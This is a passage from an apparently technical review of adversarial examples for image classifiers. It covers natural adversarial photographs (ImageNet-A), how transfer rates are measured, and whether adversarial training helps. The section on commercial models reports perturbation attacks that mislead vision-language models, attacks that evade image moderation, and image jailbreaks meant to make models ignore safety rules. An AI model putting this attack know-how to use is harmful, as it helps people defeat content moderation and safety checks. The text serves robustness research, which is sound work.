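Members of the public would probably score lower, since many would recognise an unusual animal without knowing its category. The students had also chosen the pictures from shortlists for each category, so they knew what each one was supposed to show. An insect half hidden in grass looks clearer to someone who already knows it is there. Even at 90%, the people best prepared to recognise the pictures would fail on about 750 of the 7,500, which makes those 750 doubtful as natural adversarial examples.

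The estimate is still good enough for its main purpose, because human accuracy could be 20 points lower and still be far above DeiT-base's 28.2%. An error would matter more when comparing humans with a model that scored 85%, where a few points could reverse the ranking.

### Systems with a human reviewer

A reviewer who checks every picture against its label would correct the dragonfly labelled "skunk" as easily as the panda labelled "gibbon", but this takes a lot of work because the reviewer repeats what the classifier did. Sending people only the pictures that the classifier labels with low confidence takes less work, but it can miss both kinds of example. A perturbation attack can keep altering a picture until the classifier has high confidence in the wrong label, and a classifier can be just as confident in a wrong label for an unaltered photograph, such as the dragonfly labelled "manhole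 cover". Sending reviewers a random sample as well would catch some of these errors.

Checks for tampering work only against perturbations, because natural adversarial examples haven't been altered. A program that has the original file can detect a change of a single step in a pixel's value, although it will also flag harmless compression. With natural adversarial examples, an investigator could at most notice that somebody keeps submitting pictures the model gets wrong.

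A reviewer also has to be able to answer the relevant question by looking at the image. Anyone can see that a photograph shows a dragonfly. But the users in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios ask a model whether a news photograph is genuine or a medicine is safe in pregnancy. They can't tell from the picture, so seeing its content clearly doesn't protect them.

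## Transfer to other models

An attacker who can neither inspect nor query the target has to prepare an example on another model. The example transfers if the target gets it wrong too. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the photographs in ImageNet-A transfer to every family of networks they tried, whereas most perturbations transfer only within one family. If they are right, natural adversarial examples are the better choice for an attacker without access. Checking this requires a measure of transfer that works for both kinds of example.

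### Measuring transfer

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the usual definition of transfer rate for perturbations, which is the share of adversarial examples computed on a source model that a target model also misclassifies. For a targeted attack, an example counts only if the target model gives it the label the attacker chose.

This definition can mislead because the target may have misclassified some of the photographs before anyone perturbed them. Suppose an attacker perturbs 800 photographs that model A classified correctly, so that A misclassifies all of them, and then submits the perturbed versions to models B and C.

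| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the perturbation | 200 | 40 |
| Wrong after the perturbation | 360 | 304 |
| Simple transfer rate | 360 of 800 = 45% | 304 of 800 = 38% |
| Newly wrong | 160 | 264 |
| Corrected transfer rate | 160 of 600 = 27% | 264 of 760 = 35% |

By the simple rate, B looks more vulnerable than C. But B already got 200 of the photographs wrong, so even a perturbation that did nothing would have a transfer rate of 25%. The corrected rate counts only photographs that the target originally classified correctly, and it shows that C is the more vulnerable model. (The example assumes that the perturbation never turns a wrong answer into a right one.)

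The problem affects published results. In an additional analysis, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) counts every perturbed picture that the target misclassifies as a success. Su and colleagues exclude pictures that the source model got wrong, but their definition doesn't exclude those that the target got wrong. Their most accurate network, NASNet, classifies 82.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and their least accurate, a small MobileNet, 41.5%. Out of 1,000 pictures, NASNet would get about 827 right, and MobileNet would get at most 415 of those right. The simple transfer rate from NASNet to MobileNet would therefore be at least about 50% without any perturbation.

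Large perturbation budgets require a second check, because any heavy noise can cause errors. Testing the target model on random noise of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from the computed pattern.

A natural adversarial example has no unperturbed original, so the corrected rate can't be applied to it. The equivalent baseline is the target model's error rate on the unfiltered pool of photographs. If model B misclassifies 20% of the pool but 95% of the photographs kept because model A misclassified them, A's mistakes strongly predict B's, since B would misclassify only about 20% of the kept photographs if the two models' errors were unrelated.

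Hendrycks and colleagues use a different baseline, ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, on which standard classifiers usually score 90% or more. The downloaded photographs may be harder even before filtering, so the gap between 90% and a model's ImageNet-A score combines the effect of the filter with the effect of the new source.

### ImageNet-A and models outside the filter

The two ResNet-50 networks that filtered ImageNet-A score zero on it by construction. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, list the accuracy of 27 other networks, including these:

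| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Error, or simple transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| VGG-16 | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% | 80.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 71.8% |

The other networks in the table rely on convolutions, which are pattern detectors that slide across the image. The DeiT networks are vision transformers and don't use convolutions, but they still get more than 70% of the pictures wrong, so the errors aren't specific to convolutional networks.

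This result was not guaranteed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that when researchers filtered a language test with the model BERT, BERT's errors did not reliably transfer even to the weaker GPT-1.

They also varied the training of a ResNet-50. One pretrained on a scene-recognition dataset and then trained on ImageNet scored 1.56%. Training on 80% of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve accuracy on the rest. Pretraining on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories and 14 million pictures raised accuracy to 11.4%, still less than the Res2Net and larger DeiT networks achieved with ordinary ImageNet training data. The photographs evidently expose weaknesses that models with different weights share.

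### The knee at the filter model

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) plots the accuracy of 204 ImageNet models on ImageNet-A against their clean accuracy on the same classes. The curve bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Weaker models score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above the bend, each additional percentage point of clean accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

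A simplified case shows how filtering can produce this shape. Suppose 1,000 photographs are ordered from easy to hard, and each model classifies them correctly up to some point in that order and misses the rest. The filter model gets 900 right, so the filter keeps the hardest 100. Models that get 850 or 899 right both score zero on the filtered set. A model that gets 920 right classifies 20 of the remaining 100 correctly, so its accuracy is two percentage points above the filter model's on the full pool and 20 points above it on the filtered set.

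In this simplified case, the slope above the knee is one divided by the share of photographs the filter keeps. The ResNet-50 filter kept 11% of the dragonfly photographs, which would give a slope of about nine. This is close to what Taori and colleagues found, but they measured clean accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures instead of the download pool, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Some of the steepness also comes from the accuracy scale, because a classifier that already gets more than 90% of ordinary pictures right has fewer than ten points left to gain, and going from 92% to 97% removes more than half of its errors.

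Models don't all misclassify the same pictures. AlexNet, a network from 2012 with 57% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, scores 1.77% on ImageNet-A, while the more accurate ResNet-18 scores 1.15%. The difference is about 46 photographs, but it is too large to be sampling noise. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of the model used to filter the pictures and probably shares more of its mistakes than AlexNet does, so the filter seems to lower its score more.

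Part of the difficulty of ImageNet-A is therefore specific to ResNet-50 and networks of its generation. Taori and colleagues contrast ImageNet-A with ImageNetV2, a new test set whose creators repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy initially drops much less on ImageNetV2, but better models have closed the gap slowly. The best result came from a network trained on 300 million extra images, which lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 when its clean accuracy predicted a loss of 8.6.

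The same thing happened with SWAG, another adversarially filtered test. It measures common sense by having a language model choose the most plausible continuation of a described situation. At publication, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT scored 86%, so a filtered test on which current models do poorly can still be easy for the next one.

For an attacker, the knee means that photographs collected from one model's mistakes work best on models of the same strength or weaker. They become less useful, but not useless, when the target's owner upgrades to a stronger model. DeiT-base is well above the knee and still gets 71.8% of ImageNet-A wrong, while the people who built the set get an estimated 10% wrong.

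### Why perturbations transfer

It is less obvious why a perturbation should transfer at all, since the attacker computes it from one network's gradient. The linear example from the section on perturbations gives an answer. There, the weights all had the same size, and a perturbation of 4/255 aligned with their signs shifted the score by 2.36. Now suppose that the attacker computes the perturbation on model A and submits it to model B, and the two models' weights have the same sign for 60% of the inputs. The 60% push B's score in the harmful direction and the other 40% push it back, which leaves

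(0.6 − 0.4) × 2.36 ≈ 0.47.

This is a fifth of the effect on A, but almost 80 times the effect of random noise of the same size. An attack can therefore partly transfer even when the models' gradients agree only modestly. A larger budget partly compensates for the weaker effect on B. At 16/255, B's score would shift by 1.89.

Networks' gradients agree when the networks rely on similar image features, as they often do after training on similar data. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* exploits this by computing perturbations on networks given slight adversarial training, whose gradients depend less on fragile details peculiar to one network. The attacker can also add up the gradients of several substitute models, which reinforces the directions they share and partly cancels the rest.

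Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) found in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* that perturbations transfer mostly between networks of similar design. Su and colleagues later tested this on a larger scale with 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, using each as the source for attacks on all the others, which gave 306 pairs. Between networks of different depths within the ResNet, DenseNet or VGG family, the transfer rate of one repeated-step attack was close to 100%. Between families it was often much lower. Su and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this pattern to work out which family a hidden model belongs to.

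Transfer between two networks could also work better in one direction than the other. Perturbations from the two VGG networks worked well on all the other networks, but perturbations from Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG. Su and colleagues suspect this is because the later networks build on VGG's simple design. Untargeted attacks transferred much better than targeted ones. Attacks with fewer steps also transferred better, presumably because a long search adapts the perturbation to details of the source model that other models don't share.

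The simple transfer rate counts earlier errors, which makes it too high, so it can't explain the low transfer between families. The perturbation budgets were also large, at 0.1 to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 26 to 77 steps out of 255, far above the usual ImageNet budget of 4. However, some of the networks take pictures of different sizes. Su and colleagues found that resizing a perturbed picture weakened the attack, so they cropped it or added a white border instead. An attacker who submits an ordinary photograph can resize it without this loss.

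### Commercial models

By 2025, commercial vision-language models were the targets of most interest. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, computed perturbations on an ensemble of three public models, much as Zhang and colleagues later did. The perturbations were meant to make a commercial model describe a source picture as if it were an unrelated target picture. The commercial model then described the perturbed picture and the target, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as success.

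*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved on this attack. Nie and colleagues required a similarity above 0.5.

| Study | Commercial model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | | 95% |
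| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | | 78% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | | 29% |
| Nie and colleagues | Average of six models | | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | | | | 60% |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | | | | 61% |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | | | | 97% |

The six models in the average include GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Zhao, Li and colleagues added two more substitute models to the ensemble and raised their success rates to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

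Errors that the model made before the attack hardly inflate the success rate here, because a model is very unlikely to describe an unperturbed picture as the attacker's unrelated target. AttackVLM, a 2023 attack, serves as a rough control because it used the same budget of 16/255 but succeeded at most 3% of the time, both in the tests by Li and colleagues and in those by Zhao, Li and colleagues.

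However, "success" is defined leniently. People had listed several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". In the main experiment of Zhao, Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's description matched all of them for only 20% of the pictures and Claude Sonnet 5.5's for 48%. The usual measure also relies on a language model's judgement, and the success rate can depend heavily on the choice of threshold, pictures and judge. An attack called AnyAttack succeeded on 42% of pictures against GPT-4o in the 2025 study and on 28% against GPT-6 Astra in 2026, but Nie and colleagues report an average of only 2.1% across ten commercial models.

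Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. The 2025 attack succeeded on 95% of pictures against GPT-4o and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhao, Li and colleagues ran it again, it succeeded on 40% against GPT-6 Astra and 85% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used a different judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Anthropic's model went from clearly harder to attack than OpenAI's to clearly easier. Extra reasoning did not reliably protect models either. On GPT-5.5, the attack of Nie and colleagues succeeded on 64% of pictures without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

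Nie and colleagues also tested image moderation, where errors have practical consequences. The attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. Because the models missed many pictures even before the attack, the appropriate measure is the corrected transfer rate, which counts only the pictures they had originally detected. This rate was 88% for GPT-5.5 and 98% for Claude Opus 4.8, assuming the attack never made a missed picture detectable.

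These attacks mostly need large perturbations. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed a difference in more than a third of pairs at 8/255, and a budget of 16/255 is twice that. At 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, Zhao, Li and colleagues found that every attack they tried remained weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. An attacker without access to these models therefore still needs a more noticeable change for reliable transfer.

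Transfer is still weaker between unrelated models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that combine a vision encoder, which processes the picture, with a language model. Perturbations transferred well between related encoders but only to a limited extent between unrelated ones, even when both systems used the same language model. Nie and colleagues offer an explanation for the wider transfer they achieved. They gave 1,000 captioned pictures to two public encoders and two complete vision-language models, and found that the late layers of the different networks arranged the pictures in similar ways. An attack aimed at this shared structure depends less on the peculiarities of one encoder.

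Transfer can fail completely when the attacker wants more than a wrong description. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) examined 16 open vision-language models for which earlier researchers had built image jailbreaks, pictures optimised to make a model ignore its safety rules. The image jailbreaks did not transfer between the models, but text jailbreaks did. Making a model describe a photograph of something else as a market requires only that the vision encoders process the picture similarly. A jailbreak picture also has to steer the language model that receives the encoder's output, and different systems connect the two parts differently.

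### Do natural examples transfer better?

Hendrycks and colleagues were right about transfer for the classifiers and attacks of the time, provided that any wrong answer counts as a success. DenseNet-121, which belongs to a different family from ResNet-50, gets 97.8% of ImageNet-A wrong. Su and colleagues often found much lower transfer rates between families, even with large perturbations. But ImageNet-A had advantages unrelated to its images being natural.

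Every photograph in Hendrycks and colleagues' dataset had to fool two networks on every crop. Su and colleagues did not screen their perturbed pictures this way. An attacker who kept only the pictures that fooled several networks on every crop would probably also see a higher transfer rate. Hendrycks and colleagues could be selective because they had far more photographs than they needed, but a perturbation attacker often has to use one particular picture.

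The attacks on commercial models had to make the model describe the attacker's target, which is harder than causing any mistake at all. ImageNet-A was not designed to test for specific errors, and a photograph that one model labels "manhole cover" may get quite a different wrong label from another. The evidence that an attacker can cause a specific error in a hidden model is currently much stronger for perturbations than for natural adversarial examples.

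A fair comparison would start with one pool of labelled photographs and one source model. Researchers would filter half of the pool with that model and perturb the other half against it, then test both sets on the same target models, all released after the source model or all before it. They would count the same kind of error for both sets, allow the same number of attempts, and have people check that the pictures are still clear. They would then subtract each target's baseline error rate, measured on the unfiltered pool for the filtered half and on the unperturbed originals for the perturbed half.

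No published study seems to have done this. The closest perturbation study is *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), which computes perturbations on a ResNet-50, the same design used to filter ImageNet-A, and then asks commercial models to classify the perturbed images. The success rate of a standard attack ranged from 20.6% on GPT-4o to 38.7% on one of two Claude models. The strongest attack succeeded on 59.7% of images for GPT-4o, 70.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.0% for the other Claude model.

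Perturbations from a single ResNet-50 can therefore fool models with very different designs, which the 2018 results gave little reason to expect. The rates look similar to DeiT-base's 71.8% error on ImageNet-A, but DeiT-base is much older and smaller than these targets. Comparing the two kinds of example would require running the same commercial models on the photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified and on the unfiltered pool those photographs came from.

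## Whether adversarial training helps with natural hard images

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool with small perturbations. There is a simple argument that it should also help with hard photographs that nobody has altered:

1. Adversarial training stops a classifier from relying on brittle features.
2. Classifiers fail on hard natural photographs because they rely on brittle features.
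3. Adversarial training should therefore reduce those failures.

### Two meanings of "brittle"

In the first premise, a brittle feature is a pattern that helps predict the label but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. The evidence for this premise is good. Earlier studies cited in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and are less sensitive to distorted textures and fine-grained noise.

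In the second premise, a brittle feature is one that stops working in a new scene. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images for ImageNet-A and described many such features. Networks associated snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. One network labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face.

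A small perturbation can't reverse most of these features. Suppose a classifier recognises hummingbirds by a faint pattern that shifts colour values by 2 steps out of 255, and by a feeder that is 100 steps darker than the sky behind it. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8 steps can turn the faint pattern from +2 into −6. Lightening the feeder by 8 steps and darkening the sky by 8 still leaves a contrast of 84. Adversarial training therefore discourages reliance on the faint pattern but hardly discourages reliance on the feeder, and the classifier may rely on the feeder more than before.

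If this is right, adversarial training should help most with pictures that keep an object's shape but change its fine texture, such as drawings, and less with photographs in which a large, clearly visible part of the scene is misleading.

The black and white colouring of the dragonfly that a network labelled "skunk" is also a high-contrast cue. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to reduce reliance on texture directly by training a network on Stylized ImageNet, which is ImageNet with textures taken from paintings. This training raised accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 1.31% to 2.09%, and lowered clean accuracy on the same 200 categories from 89.22% to 65.87%. Either texture explains few of the errors, or the network was too weak to improve much on ImageNet-A.

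### Two experiments on ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues tested adversarial training twice and got opposite results. For the 2019 preprint, they trained a ResNeXt-50 from scratch on the 200 ImageNet-A categories. They trained one copy on ordinary images and three on adversarially perturbed images, choosing each image's perturbation budget at random between 0 and 8/255.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy, 200 categories | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
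|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.22% | 1.31% |
| With random noise | 88.93% | 2.13% |
| With one-step FGSM perturbations | 83.95% | 2.28% |
| With ten-step PGD perturbations | 81.88% | 2.69% |

PGD training doubled accuracy on ImageNet-A, but that meant only about 100 more correct answers on 7,500 photographs, and it lowered clean accuracy by more than seven points. On a mixture of ordinary ImageNet pictures and pictures like those in ImageNet-A, the PGD-trained network would make fewer mistakes than the normally trained one only if at least 84% of the pictures were of the hard kind. Training with random noise, which requires no attack, produced 59% of the gain with 4% of the loss, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the worst perturbation.

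For the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and compared it with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by Wong, Rice and Kolter. The ordinary model scored 2.17% and the adversarially trained model scored 1.68%, a difference of 37 photographs.

The 2019 comparison is the better experiment because its four networks differed only in the perturbations. The two networks in the 2021 comparison came from different teams, and Wong and colleagues had designed their method to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. Such differences in training matter a great deal when scores are this low. Xie and colleagues report 3.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, while Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues report 4.49% in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (2022). The gap between the lowest and highest scores of these ordinary networks is nearly five times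 the gap that the 2021 paper attributes to adversarial training.

The 2019 gain is uncertain for the same reason. The 2021 paper reports 4.81% accuracy for an ordinary network of the same ResNeXt-50 design, so some other change in training raised accuracy by 3.5 points, more than the 1.4 points gained with PGD.

All these networks also get near the lowest possible score on this test, because its filter kept only photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong. Adversarial training might have helped them with moderately hard photographs without raising their scores on this test.

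Other training changes did raise a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from near zero. Cutout, which hides a random patch of each training picture, brought it to 4.4%. Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, brought it to 6.6%, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, brought it to 7.3%. A network of this kind can therefore improve measurably on ImageNet-A, but adversarial training produced at most a small improvement.

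The objection still has some merit, because these methods can also raise clean accuracy. When Herrmann and colleagues applied CutMix and Mixup to a vision transformer, its clean accuracy rose by 2.7 and 4.9 points. Adversarial training lowered the ResNeXt-50's clean accuracy, which by itself would tend to lower its score on any harder test. Testing whether adversarial training changes how well a network classifies unusual images requires separating that effect from the general loss of accuracy.

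### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues introduced two measures for this purpose. They imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted test beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. If acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, the effective robustness of a model f is

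ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where β gives the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 ImageNet models trained without any special method for robustness. They converted accuracies to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fitted a straight line. On this scale, an improvement from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 50% to 68%.

Relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings to a given model. If f′ is the model after the change, then

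τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

Suppose that ordinary models with 90% clean accuracy score 76% on the shifted test, and those with 80% score 60%. The model that scores 80% on clean images and 75% on the shifted test then has an effective robustness of 75 − 60 = +15 points. But if someone made it by adversarially training a model with 90% clean accuracy, its relative robustness is 75 − 76 = −1 point. It does much better on the shifted test than ordinary models with the same clean accuracy, but slightly worse than it did before adversarial training.

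The two measures are connected. If the original model lies exactly on the trend, so that acc₂(f) = β(acc₁(f)), then

τ(f′) = ρ(f′) − [β(acc₁(f)) − β(acc₁(f′))].

The term in brackets is the loss in shifted-test accuracy due to lower clean accuracy. In the example, it is 76 − 60 = 16 points. Adversarial training improves accuracy on a shifted test only if its effective gain exceeds this loss, which can happen if the gain is large or if clean accuracy stays high.

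Effective robustness helps show whether training changed what a model relies on. Relative robustness compares two models' accuracy on the shifted test, so it is more useful for choosing between them.

### The study of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used adversarial training, special data augmentation or network changes intended to improve robustness. The conditions included PGD attacks with max-norm budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255, and others with small ℓ2 budgets.

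Models that resisted perturbations better did not tend to perform better on ImageNetV2, a careful replication of the original test set. Among models with extra training data or a robustness method, the correlation between effective robustness to PGD attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. The corresponding correlation for artificial corruptions such as blur and noise was 0.24. However, hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little for any measure to predict. Among the more accurate models, one of the largest values was 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 categories. A correlation across very different models also doesn't estimate how adversarial training affects a given model.

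Adversarial training had a better chance of helping on video. Taori and colleagues used two collections of short frame sequences in which neighbouring frames look alike to people but a classifier can label them differently. They measured accuracy on a central frame, and then on whichever of the surrounding 20 or so frames was worst for the model. This resembles a perturbation attack, but uses real frames instead of computed changes.

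| Test | Average effective robustness | Average relative robustness, ResNet-50 models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |

The adversarially trained models lost less accuracy between the central frame and the worst one than ordinary models with the same starting point. But they recognised fewer central frames, and on average the ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the worst frames. Their stability is therefore of little use, except perhaps in a system that only needs to avoid switching labels between frames. Accuracy alone doesn't measure how much switching they would avoid.

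The results were much better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. A model that combined PGD training with a network modified to suppress noise in its internal signals had an effective robustness of +22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7. By the formula above, and assuming that the original model was on the trend, lower clean accuracy reduced the model's ImageNet-R accuracy by about 17 points, which the effective gain more than offset. The modified network may account for some of that gain.

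Renditions usually keep an object's shape but change its surface, so adversarial training should help with them, judging by the hummingbird example. The gain is also large compared with other methods' gains. DeepAugment and AugMix, two forms of data augmentation, together had an effective robustness of +11.2 points on ImageNet-R, and the best model with extra training data had +29.1.

### AdvProp

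Xie and colleagues wanted to train on perturbed pictures without losing accuracy on clean ones. They suspected the loss came from batch normalisation, a common step in image networks that rescales internal signals using their average and spread over the current batch of pictures. Suppose a signal averages 0 on clean pictures and 2 on perturbed ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the average is 1, which is wrong for both. If the network keeps using that average after training, it rescales the signals from clean pictures incorrectly.

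Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalisation layers and shares all other weights. In each training step, it

1. takes a batch of clean pictures;
2. computes perturbations against the network with its auxiliary normalisation layers;
3. runs the clean pictures through the main layers and the perturbed ones through the auxiliary layers;
4. adds the two losses and adjusts the weights.

After training, AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers, so the finished model lacks the normalisation it used to classify perturbed pictures during training. Herrmann and colleagues point out that neither they nor AdvProp's developers were concerned with resistance to attacks. AdvProp shows that perturbed pictures can be useful training data, but not that a model which resists attacks does better on natural photographs.

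Xie and colleagues trained four ResNets on equal numbers of clean and perturbed pictures, with a budget of 4 steps. Clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.2 points with shared normalisation but rose by 0.4 to 0.8 points with separate normalisation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reported a similar gain of 0.8 points for ResNet-50 in a re-implementation, and a much larger gain of 6.0 points on ImageNet-R.

The budget also has to suit the network. Earlier studies that found only harm had used budgets of 16 steps with Inception networks or ResNets. Xie and colleagues mostly used 1 to 4 steps with EfficientNets, a family of networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. AdvProp raised B0's clean accuracy from 77.3% to 77.6% with a budget of 1 step but lowered it to 77.1% with 4. For B7, 4 steps worked better than 1, and 6 worked slightly better still. When Xie and colleagues trained only on perturbed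 pictures, as Mądry and colleagues had done, B3's clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2% even with a budget of 4.

AdvProp improved all eight EfficientNets on ImageNet-A, but the smaller ones gained little.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, AdvProp | ImageNet-A, ordinary | ImageNet-A, AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 81.9% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 29.4% | 34.4% |
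| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 37.7% | 44.7% |

B7's gain of 7.0 points on ImageNet-A is the strongest result there for training with small perturbations. It is far above the floor, and clean accuracy rose as well. Its relative robustness is positive, but its effective robustness may be close to zero. From the ordinary B5 to the ordinary B7, clean accuracy rises by 0.8 points and accuracy on ImageNet-A by 8.3. At that rate, the 0.7 points of clean accuracy that AdvProp added to B7 would correspond to a gain of about 7.3 points on ImageNet-A without any special robustness. By this estimate, AdvProp made B7 a better classifier in general, much as enlarging the network would have.

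The comparison is rough, because larger EfficientNets also take larger pictures, which by itself helps on ImageNet-A. But AdvProp seems to have some benefit beyond higher clean accuracy. B7 trained on a mix of clean and adversarial pictures with shared normalisation layers reached 85.1% clean accuracy but only 40.4% on ImageNet-A. AdvProp, which normalises the two kinds of picture separately, was 0.1 points better on clean pictures and 4.3 points better on ImageNet-A, a gap far too large for the difference in clean accuracy to explain.

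### Perturbations at several scales

Vision transformers usually have no batch normalisation, so Herrmann and colleagues needed another way to combine clean and perturbed images. They traced the mismatch between the two to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Adversarial training usually applies dropout only to clean images, so perturbed images train the whole network while clean images train only parts of it. Herrmann and colleagues switched off the same parts for both.

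They also replaced the usual perturbation with a pyramid of three:

x′ = clip(x + 20·δ₃₂ + 10·δ₁₆ + δ₁).

Here δ₃₂ shifts whole blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, δ₁₆ shifts 16 by 16 blocks, and δ₁ shifts single pixels. Each δ can be at most 6/255 before multiplication, and "clip" keeps colour values in their legal range. A large block can therefore become lighter or darker by 120 steps, while a single pixel can move only 6 steps more than its neighbours in the same block. These changes go far outside the usual norm ball, but they act more like uneven lighting, whereas changing every pixel independently by 120 steps could destroy the object.

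Herrmann and colleagues trained a medium-sized vision transformer, ViT-B/16, in five ways. One of their tests was ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.92% | 17.48% | 29.30% | 38.24% |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72% | 17.81% | 28.72% | 39.01% |
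| Random pyramid noise | 80.06% | 19.15% | 29.41% | 39.78% |
| Computed pixel perturbations, 4/255 | 80.42% | 19.15% | 30.11% | 45.39% |
| Computed pyramid perturbations | 81.71% | 22.99% | 32.92% | 47.66% |

Norm-bounded pixel perturbations, the kind used in ordinary adversarial training, added 1.7 points on ImageNet-A. Random pyramid noise added the same amount, so computing small perturbations had no advantage over adding large random ones on these photographs. On ImageNet-R, the computed perturbations were clearly better, adding 7.2 points compared with 1.5 for the random noise.

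Pyramid perturbations helped on every test, adding 5.5 points on ImageNet-A. They also helped when Herrmann and colleagues first trained the network on the larger ImageNet-21K, raising ImageNet-A accuracy from 55.8% to 62.4%. These results support training on structured, visible changes more than they support the norm ball. However, a simpler change, fine-tuning the ordinary network on images of 384 by 384 pixels instead of 224 by 224, produced a larger gain on ImageNet-A, from 17.5% to 26.2%.

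The perturbations may not even need to be the worst ones for each picture. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) used one pyramid perturbation for all training pictures and updated it during training. In one comparison, this raised clean accuracy by up to 1.97 points, against 0.62 for perturbations computed separately for each picture, and reduced training time from 36.5 to 26.6 hours.

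### Renditions and hard photographs

Herrmann and colleagues repeated their pixel training with several other networks. The next table shows how many points each network gained or lost compared with its ordinary version. ViT-Ti/16 is a much smaller transformer, MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor attention, and the ResNet-50 used separate normalisation as in AdvProp.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
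|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +0.50 | +1.67 | +7.15 |
| ViT-B/16, no dropout for perturbed pictures | −0.57 | −2.21 | +9.59 |
| ResNet-50 | +0.67 | +1.54 | +5.51 |
| Discrete ViT | +0.20 | −1.24 | +6.30 |
| MLP-Mixer | −1.10 | −0.91 | +5.92 |
| ViT-Ti/16, weak augmentation | +1.08 | −0.41 | +8.86 |
| ViT-Ti/16, stronger augmentation | −1.49 | −0.64 | +4.76 |

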